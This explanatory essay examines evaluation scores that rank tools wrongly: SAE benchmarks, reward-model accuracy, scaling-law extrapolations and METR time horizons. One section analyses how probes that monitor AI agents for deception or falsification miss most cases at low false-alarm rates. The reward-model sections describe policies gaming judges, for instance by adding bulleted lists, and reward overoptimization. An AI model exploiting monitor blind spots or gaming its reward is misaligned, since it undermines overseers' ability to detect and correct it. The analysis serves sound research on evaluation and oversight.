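| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that sparse probing and causal editing scores change little when the limit is tightened from 0.80 to 0.95. Freezing the directions completely, as in the bottom row, has a much larger effect, lowering causal editing by 0.12 and explained variance by 0.26. The 18° of movement still allowed at 0.95 evidently lets the SAE learn something useful.

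The encoder is still trained in both the frozen and soft-frozen decoder baselines. Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A soft-frozen latent could therefore respond to the right concept even though its decoder direction is mostly random, so some of its high interpretability may be genuine.

The frozen encoder is the better baseline for claims about what activates a latent. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90. The frozen encoder still achieved 62% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance in sparse probing.

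## Evaluation scores that rank tools wrongly

Researchers who compare several probes, SAE designs or reward models usually keep the one with the highest score and build their next experiments on it. If the score ranks the wrong tool first, those experiments start from the wrong design.

### Probes at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUROC can favor the wrong probe because it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including rates that nobody would accept. If D(f) is the share of deceptive examples that a probe catches when it flags a share f of the honest ones, then

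AUROC = ∫₀¹ D(f) df

which is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. A monitor that reads every conversation may have to keep f at 1% or lower, and this range makes up only a hundredth of the average.

A probe with a higher AUROC can catch fewer deceptive examples at a low false-alarm rate, as two invented probes show. Probe A catches none of the deceptive examples at false-alarm rates below 2% and all of them above that, so its AUROC is 0.98. Probe B catches a share D(f) = 0.8 + 0.2f of them at false-alarm rate f, so its AUROC is 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, probe B catches about 80% of the deceptive examples, while probe A catches none.

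The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* is more like probe A. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the falsifying runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 56.8% at 2%. Suppose a monitor with these rates checks 100,000 messages, 100 of which contain a falsification. At the 2% setting, it finds 57 of them and raises 1,998 false alarms. At the 1% setting, it finds 19 and raises 999, so halving the false alarms also cuts detections by two thirds.

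Detection at a low false-alarm rate is harder to measure than AUROC. With 1,000 honest test examples, the ten highest-scoring examples determine the 1% threshold, and the true false-alarm rate at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. If a probe's detection rate triples between false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%, its measured detection rate is therefore very uncertain. Measuring detection well at this threshold takes many thousands of honest examples.

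### Two SAE scores that fall during training

Most comparisons of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin checked six of its tests by repeating each one on the same SAE, tracking the scores through training, and comparing them with the ground truth on artificial data.

Two of the tests did badly. Both train a probe and then switch off some of the SAE's latents to see what happens to it:

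- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe. The probe learns to recognize a profession from data in which, say, all the doctors are men, so it can rely on gender instead. The test switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the resulting loss in accuracy this repairs.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of four professions. It switches off the N latents that matter most to one of the probes. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three.

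Chanin trained four very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. TPP rose slightly over training with the usual setting of 10 latents switched off, but fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more switched off. SCR fell even at the usual setting for two of the four, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, so someone who relied on it would conclude that training was making these SAEs worse.

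A falling score is suspicious but doesn't prove that the test is wrong. Training can make an SAE worse in some respects, for example by encouraging feature absorption, which lowers the loss. The artificial data give clearer evidence because their true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on data from *SynthSAEBench*, measured how closely each SAE's latents matched the true features, and calculated the rank correlation between this match and each test score. A correlation of 1 means that the test ranks the SAEs correctly, and −1 means that it reverses the order.

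| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its usual setting, TPP was unrelated to how well an SAE matched the true features. SCR ranked the SAEs fairly well when it switched off 10 latents, but roughly in reverse order when it switched off 500. This is probably because a good SAE represents gender in one or a few latents, so switching off hundreds more removes information that the probe needs. A worse SAE spreads gender over many latents, so switching off more of them helps.

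At its usual setting, SCR also scored a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across four versions of the artificial data. This is weaker evidence because three of those versions had only five trained SAEs each. With five SAEs, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.5 when there is no real relationship.

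### The minimum reliable difference

Even a valid test can rank SAEs wrongly if its score changes from run to run. SAEBench tests involve random choices, such as which examples to use and which latents to inspect. Chanin ran each test five times on one of Google DeepMind's public SAEs, changing only the test's seed.

Suppose someone tests two SAEs once each, and each score has a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2·σ. If σ were known exactly, the scores of two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 · √2 · σ, or 2.77σ, only 5% of the time.

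But σ is unknown. The best estimate is the standard deviation s over the five runs, and five runs could easily give too small a value. Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776, the value for five runs (four degrees of freedom). The minimum reliable difference is then

2.776 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93s

| Test | Average score | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
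| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For example, if one SAE scores 0.174 on SCR with 10 latents and another scores 0.200, the second SAE's 15% lead could easily be noise, because the difference of 0.026 is below the minimum reliable difference of 0.031. For TPP with 10 latents, the minimum reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

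Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula for S runs of each SAE is t · s · √(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The paper gives about 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but these values leave out the factor of √2. With it, the formula gives 2.27s and 1.46s.

The threshold is also valid only for comparing two SAEs. If a team tests four equally good SAEs on SCR with 10 latents, the best will beat the worst by about 2.06s on average, or 0.016, which would look like a 9% improvement. A team that tries many variants and reports the best therefore needs a stricter threshold.

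### Telling similar SAEs apart

Repeating a test measures only the test's own noise. A claim that one design is better than another also has to allow for the training seed. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used. He trained each variant with three seeds and scored it at nine points during training. For each score, he then calculated

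variant share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_time)

where V_variant is the variance between the variants' averages, V_seed the variance between seeds of the same variant, and V_time the variance between points in the same training run. In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials.

Only seven of the 34 scores passed 0.20. Four were basic reconstruction measures from SAEBench, such as explained variance and the share of latents that are alive. These gave the same ranking with every seed, but Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the true features. The other three were sae-probes with one latent and with five latents, and one part of RAVEL, a causal editing test.

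The borderline results involve some luck. The sae-probes score passed with one and five latents but not with two, ten or sixteen, for no obvious reason. The variance shares are better evidence than the nine scores that favored a different variant with each of the three seeds, because random picks would produce about 13 such scores out of 34.

For some scores, the training seed mattered far more than the SAE variant. In sparse probing with one latent, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the variant for 5%. Rerunning the test on the same SAEs wouldn't help, because the SAEs differ from seed to seed, so the researcher has to train each variant several times.

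Scores from different tests were moderately correlated for the four very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar variants, the average was 0.08. The benchmark is therefore least useful for comparing similar variants, which is what most work on SAE design does.

### Why sae-probes did best

Like ordinary sparse probing, sae-probes tests whether a few latents are enough to recognize a concept. But it uses 113 datasets instead of five, and it sets the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights by cross-validation rather than in advance.

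Averaging over more datasets reduces noise. If each dataset adds independent noise of the same size, going from five datasets to 113 divides the noise in the average by √(113/5), or about 4.8. The measured standard deviation fell from 0.009 to 0.001 with one latent, but only from 0.003 to 0.002 with five latents. Cross-validation probably helps too, because a badly chosen penalty can make a good latent look useless. The audit didn't test the two changes separately. SCR and TPP use only two datasets each, so adding more would be an obvious way to improve them.

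But sae-probes tests only the SAE's encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, so that every latent wrote the wrong direction into the reconstruction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and the interpretability score, which also uses only the encoder, stayed at 0.790. The score on RAVEL, which uses the decoder to edit activations, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A team that relied on sae-probes alone could therefore choose an SAE that is useless for steering a model.

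Sparse probing also distinguishes poorly between SAEs that score high. On the artificial data, probes using 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Reward models have a similar problem, because developers choose them by accuracy on held-out comparisons but use them to train policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a model built for judging. Both are used as generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing the better of two responses.

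The judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues looked at the judges' reasons. They define spurious correctness as the share of a judge's correct verdicts for which its reasons don't match a reference explanation. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic response, but only because it has a bulleted list. The table gives accuracy and spurious correctness in percent.

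| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

If a judge gives higher scores to responses with lists, a policy can raise its reward by adding lists to bad responses, so the judge's benchmark accuracy doesn't carry over to training.

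Lai and colleagues combine the two numbers into a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, the score is 0.741 × 0.60 = 44% for Qwen3-14B and 0.747 × 0.41 = 31% for RRM-32B. Across the reward models they tested, the fidelity score correlated at 0.947 with the performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for accuracy.

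The gap between these correlations depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published scores of the other six policies give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, so accuracy was a good guide except in the one case where training went badly wrong. That exception still matters because avoiding a collapse is one of the main reasons to test a reward model in advance.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, or compiled them from human comments, and then checked whether other models' reasons matched them. A judge could lose points for giving different but valid reasons. The reasons a judge writes down also may not be what determined its verdict.

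Training judges to give better reasons helped. When Qwen3-14B was rewarded only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, to 46.9%. When the reward also required matching reasons, accuracy was 76.3% and spurious correctness was 29.2%. Policies trained with the verdict-only judge scored 59.4 on average, compared with 61.7 for those trained with the judge that was also rewarded for its reasons.

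### Reward variance

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor choice for training. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, while training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread by reward variance, the variance of the rewards for responses that the policy generates to a prompt.

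Suppose that a policy chooses among three responses with equal probability, and that two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 gets one of them wrong, so its accuracy is 67%. The reward variance is 0.00007 for model 1 and 0.20 for model 2.

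If the policy has one adjustable number per response, which sets how likely that response is, training changes the number at a rate of

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the probability of response y. For the best response, this is 0.0033 with model 1 and 0.21 with model 2. With model 1, all the rates are close to zero, which means that the training objective is nearly flat. The average true quality of the policy's responses at first rises 45 times as fast with the less accurate model.

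Multiplying all of model 1's rewards by 50 would solve the problem here, which is why Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale. But a common scale doesn't help if model 1 also gives rewards of 10 and −10 to responses that the policy almost never writes. Those responses then determine the scale, and the rewards for likely responses stay close together.

Razin's team proved a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The limit is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so it is ten times higher when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. It applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score, however accurate the reward model is.

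They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the ground-truth rewards closer together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. The sixth model improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate ones did.

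After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them designed to make the point, so they aren't evidence that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

High variance helps by speeding up training, but in longer runs the true reward leveled off sooner with the inaccurate models and sometimes fell. Some training methods, such as the widely used GRPO, may also reduce the problem. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would remove the difference in scale between the two models in the example. The theory assumes training without this step, but the team reports that the theory's conclusions hold for GRPO in practice.

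Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models, so a single leaderboard ranking can't be right for all of them. Accuracy is a better guide for best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Harmful and harmless errors

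Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, though some errors have little effect on training. According to the formula above, training makes a response less likely if its reward is below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 2.0, and a reward model gives the better of two responses 0.5 and the worse one 1.0. The ranking is wrong, but training will generally make both responses less likely.

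Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, turn this into a score called harm-aware accuracy. It counts a comparison as correct if

highest reward of a rejected response < max(reward of the preferred response, average reward)

The error in the example therefore doesn't count. If the two rewards were 2.5 and 3.0, it would.

Some reward errors can speed up training. In one of the team's simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response, training with the true rewards makes it concentrate on that response and stay there for a long time. If the mediocre response is wrongly given a reward of −1, the policy moves directly to the best response.

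Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of almost 0.3, so the improvement is promising at best. The team concludes that judging reward models reliably remains an open problem.

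### Benchmarks that did predict the outcome

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark has predicted training results when the benchmark closely matched the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark of 8,576 questions about ten cultures, in which a reward model must pick the one appropriate response from four. They trained the same language model with 17 different reward models and tested the resulting models on cultural tasks. Accuracy on the new benchmark explained more than 60% of the variance in the trained models' scores. Accuracy on a benchmark translated from general English questions explained less than 10%.

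*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,500 pairs of correct and incorrect calls to external software. Most of the models taken from the general RewardBench leaderboard did poorly, despite their high scores there. The paper reports a strong correlation between accuracy on its own benchmark and performance on actual tool-use tasks.

General benchmarks can still rule out bad reward models. NVIDIA's researchers used RewardBench to choose a reward model for their own language models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the one with the highest score didn't always produce the best policy. The researchers compared four sizes of reward model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, which scored between 92.0% and 95.2%. The smallest was prone to rewarding long responses, but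 its score of 92.0% did not reveal this. Like SAEBench, RewardBench seems to separate very different tools better than similar ones.

### Reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization occurs when the reward keeps rising while the policy gets worse, as in the run with RRM-32B. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it systematically in a 2023 paper. They treated one reward model as the truth and trained policies against weaker imitations of it. Razin and Shang use the same kind of setup.

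Overoptimization still occurs, but developers have several ways to delay it. They often train for only a few passes through the data, or add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. NVIDIA's team used such a penalty with its 7-billion-parameter reward model, and training collapsed after about 350 steps. Limiting extreme rewards and changing how the loss averages over tokens delayed the collapse to about 950 steps. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures.

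## Extrapolations that diverge beyond the data

A scaling law's close fit to small training runs is only weak evidence for its forecasts of much larger ones, because several curves can fit the same data equally well and then diverge at larger scales.

### Two curves that agree on the data

In an invented example, ten training runs span a hundredfold range of compute. Let x be a run's compute divided by that of the smallest run. Two curves could describe the loss:

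curve A: L = 1.5 + 2.00·x^(−0.100)

curve B: L = 2.0 + 1.51·x^(−0.146)

| x | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.510 |
| 10 | 3.089 | 3.079 |
| 100 | 2.762 | 2.771 |
| 30,000 | 2.213 | 2.335 |

Within the data, from x = 1 to x = 100, the curves differ in loss by at most about 0.01. At x = 30,000, which is 300 times the compute of the largest run, they differ by 0.12. Curve A's loss there is 2.213, and curve B doesn't reach that loss until x is about 660,000, or 22 times as much compute. Only curve A ever reaches a loss of 2.0, at about x = 1,000,000.

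The curves look alike on the data because a higher floor can compensate for a steeper decline. Only runs large enough to approach the floor would clearly distinguish them. If curve A is true, the ten runs are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and each loss has a random error of 0.02, curve B will still fit the data better about 28% of the time. A hundred runs over the same range would reduce this to about 4%, but they are expensive, and the calculation assumes that one of the two curves is right.

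### Fits as good as the standard one

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far extrapolations can diverge on four real datasets, from the Chinchilla paper, Llama 3, Apple and an open project called Delphi. They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla formula in the standard way, running L-BFGS from 3,125 starting points. This left the fitting loss 2% to 180% above the minimum. They then looked for other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well, and picked those with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest run's compute. The two extremes' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

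Some of this range comes from poor optimization, since when a fit's error is far above the minimum, many other fits do at least as well. More starting points usually narrowed the range, though on Llama 3 a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. But the search for extreme predictions was only local, so the true ranges are at least as wide as the ones it found.

Extrapolations can remain ambiguous even when the optimization is nearly perfect. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial losses for budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, with 2% noise, and fitted a curve with three parameters, E + A·C^(−α). The predicted compute needed to reach the same loss differed 74.6-fold between two fits whose fitting loss was within 1% of the minimum. The researchers designed the data to have several good fits, so a gap this large is possible but not necessarily typical.

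The standard forecast can still be right when good fits give a wide range of predictions. "Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit" tests Delphi's forecasts against seven larger models, trained with up to 300 times the compute of the fitted runs. But the fitting loss alone could not have shown beforehand which of the many good fits to trust.

### Certified fitting by branch and bound

Restarting an optimizer can find a better fit, but it can't prove that no better one exists. Mlodozeniec and Frei obtain such a proof with branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once. For a curve that depends only on compute, they rewrite the formula as

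L = E + G·r^s, with s = ln(C/C_min) and r = e^(−α)

where C_min is the compute of the smallest run and G is the part of that run's predicted loss above E. The curve is the same as before. But s is never negative for a run in the data, so raising E, G or r can never lower a prediction.

This makes it easy to bound the predictions of every curve in a box, which is a range of values for each parameter. Suppose a box contains values of E from 1.6 to 1.8, G from 1.0 to 1.2 and r from 0.6 to 0.7. For a run with s = 2, the lowest prediction is 1.6 + 1.0·0.6² = 1.96 and the highest is 1.8 + 1.2·0.7² = 2.39. If the observed loss is 2.50, every curve in the box is at least 4% too low for this run. Averaging the penalties for these unavoidable errors over all runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.

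The search then works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains all the parameter values under consideration. Compute its lower bound, and test the curves at its lowest and highest corners. Keep the better one as the best fit so far.
2. Take the box with the smallest lower bound and cut it in half along its widest side.
3. Compute a lower bound for each half and test its corners. If one of them fits better than the best fit so far, it takes that fit's place.
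4. Discard any half whose lower bound is no better than the best fit's loss, because it can't contain an improvement.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the best fit's loss is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest remaining lower bound.

At that point, no curve in the original box can improve on the best fit by more than the tolerance. A second search finds the range of predictions among all nearly optimal fits. It examines the boxes with the most extreme predictions first and discards those that can't fit the data well enough. For the artificial three-parameter example, each search took less than a minute. For the five-parameter formula, the second search required too much computation at the tolerances needed, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from a local search.

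### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate applies only to the chosen family of curves, so it can be mathematically correct while the true value lies far outside the certified band. In the artificial example, the losses came from a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the data, which the fitted formula can't reproduce. At 3 × 10²³ operations, the certified band of predictions runs from 0.120 to 0.239, but the function that generated the data gives about 0.045.

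The minimum fitting loss of about 0.000059 corresponds to an average error of roughly 6% per run, although the noise was only 2%. Someone who knew the noise level, for example from repeating a few runs with new seeds, could have concluded that the formula was wrong. This check can't detect a wrong formula that fits to within the noise.

The proof also covers only fits inside the starting box, which in the artificial example contained exponents only up to 0.71. If the best exponent were 0.9, the method would correctly certify the best fit within the box but miss the better one outside it. A best fit at the edge of the box suggests that the box is too small.

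The band covers curves that nearly minimize the fitting loss on one set of runs. It isn't a confidence interval, because training the same models with new seeds would give different runs, and the 1% cutoff is a choice that doesn't depend on how noisy the runs are.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Forecasts of AI capabilities often use a different measure, which requires two fits, one on top of the other. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs. The evaluation nonprofit METR has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

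P(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. For example, a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 should complete about 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 24 minutes.

The second fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates:

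log₂ h = a + (release date)/T

where T is the doubling time. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated a T of about seven months since 2019 and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

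METR warned in a May 2026 notice that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. The notice appeared on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that explains METR's method. The page also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who set the times lacked the background knowledge an employee would have.

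### How much a single horizon depends on the analysis

METR (2026) explains in a note on modeling assumptions that its fits had mistakenly included a penalty on β², which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimates for earlier models changed less, so the mistake had also distorted the comparison between old and new models.

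Failures on very short tasks can raise the time horizon estimated from a logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so an occasional failure adds a lot to the loss. The optimizer reduces the loss by flattening the curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this effect with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. When METR replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours.

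The curve can also make the horizon estimate too low. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It completed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the whole curve down. According to the essay, the range that mattered had only 14 tasks, too few to support conclusions about AI timelines.

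METR tried about ten other curves and found that reasonable ones lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Most results stayed within the published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks. For most other models, the change was only 5–10%.

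The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that all the models share:

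ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − β·f(log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success and a is the model's ability. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for the similarity of repeated attempts. When a model tried the same task several times, the attempts all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

The curve f was nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Growth in the horizon within this region therefore reflects a smaller improvement in AI than the same growth elsewhere. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast there, an improvement that would normally double the horizon multiplies it by 2⁴ = 16, enough to cross the whole region.

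Both new versions predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line did, on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian computed. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence against reading much into the jump from a few minutes to half an hour. It hardly changes the recent horizons, because all the curves nearly coincided for the strongest models.

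It isn't evidence against the exponential trend either, because the models don't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian found that the ability scores a, after rescaling, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where it is wrong about the length of task that an AI model completes half the time.

The flat region, where longer tasks are barely harder, matters more for forecasts. METR's tasks end at about 30 hours, and beyond that difficulty could level off or rise steeply with length. A forecast of week-long horizons assumes that difficulty increases from day-long to week-long tasks by as much as the shorter tasks suggest. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect this in advance, and a straight-line fit would not reveal a change in the relationship between length and difficulty.

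### Whether the doubling time is robust

The strongest evidence for the trend is that most of these problems change the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every human time were too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon would be too long by the same factor. This would raise log₂ h by 1.2 for every model, moving the line up without changing its slope, just as a constant-factor error in the best model size leaves the scaling exponent correct. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the error would shift the date of any given horizon by a little over four months.

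ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through both fits. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised individual horizons by 28–47%. The analysis could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the short ones, which could change the slope.

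Results from other domains give partial support. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to areas including self-driving and computer use, and reported similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. In video understanding, however, the time a task takes humans poorly predicted AI success, so a time horizon means little there.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, found that models' time horizons on the website's computational math problems doubled about every 75 days, but they fitted this trend line to only seven models. The horizons also depended heavily on how they defined human time, because the site records only how long after a problem's publication each person solved it. Using the 50 fastest people instead of the single fastest raised GPT-5.4's horizon from 2.7 to 107 hours,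 a factor of 40, and Claude Opus 4.6's by a factor of 14. Errors in human time don't always cancel, and they can change the trend when they differ between models.

Old models can also have a large effect on the slope. In an invented example, six models released six months apart have horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 minutes. Two much older models, released 48 and 36 months before the first of these, fail nearly every task, so the analyst has to assign them a minimum horizon. A straight-line fit to all eight models gives a doubling time of 5.6 months if that minimum is one second and 7.8 months if it is ten seconds. A fit to only the six newer models gives 6.0 months and doesn't depend on the minimum.

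### Parameters, curves and causes

Even if the exponential is the right curve, its doubling time is uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated it at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 90-fold at the fast end of this interval and 26-fold at the slow end. Data from more models and tasks would narrow the range.

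The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the exponential is the wrong curve. Moss fitted four kinds of curve to METR's data and found that they fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but very different forecasts. The two invented forecasts below both start with a doubling time of 4.3 months. In the second, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Years ahead | Growth with constant doubling time | Growth with shrinking doubling time |
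|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7-fold | 9-fold |
| 2 | 48-fold | 220-fold |
| 3 | 330-fold | 150,000-fold |

After a year, the two forecasts differ by much less than the error in a single horizon estimate. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted models released through March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and adds that small changes in the data would give very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means nobody could detect one from the data until growth came near it.

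A well-chosen curve with precise parameters still fails if the process behind it changes. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Doubling every seven months, the rate since 2019, would have raised it to about 7 hours by November 2026. Doubling every four months, the faster rate that METR thought possible for 2024, would have raised it to 32 hours. METR reported 27 hours, which is much closer to the second forecast, although it was measured on a different set of tasks. The error bars around the seven-month trend describe the scatter of past models, so they could not have included the effect of a new training method.

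Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that the speed-up may be limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as math and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. METR's November update is consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

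Knowing the cause of a trend can help predict when it will end, but not reliably. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of all compute. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. The doubling time was 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year.

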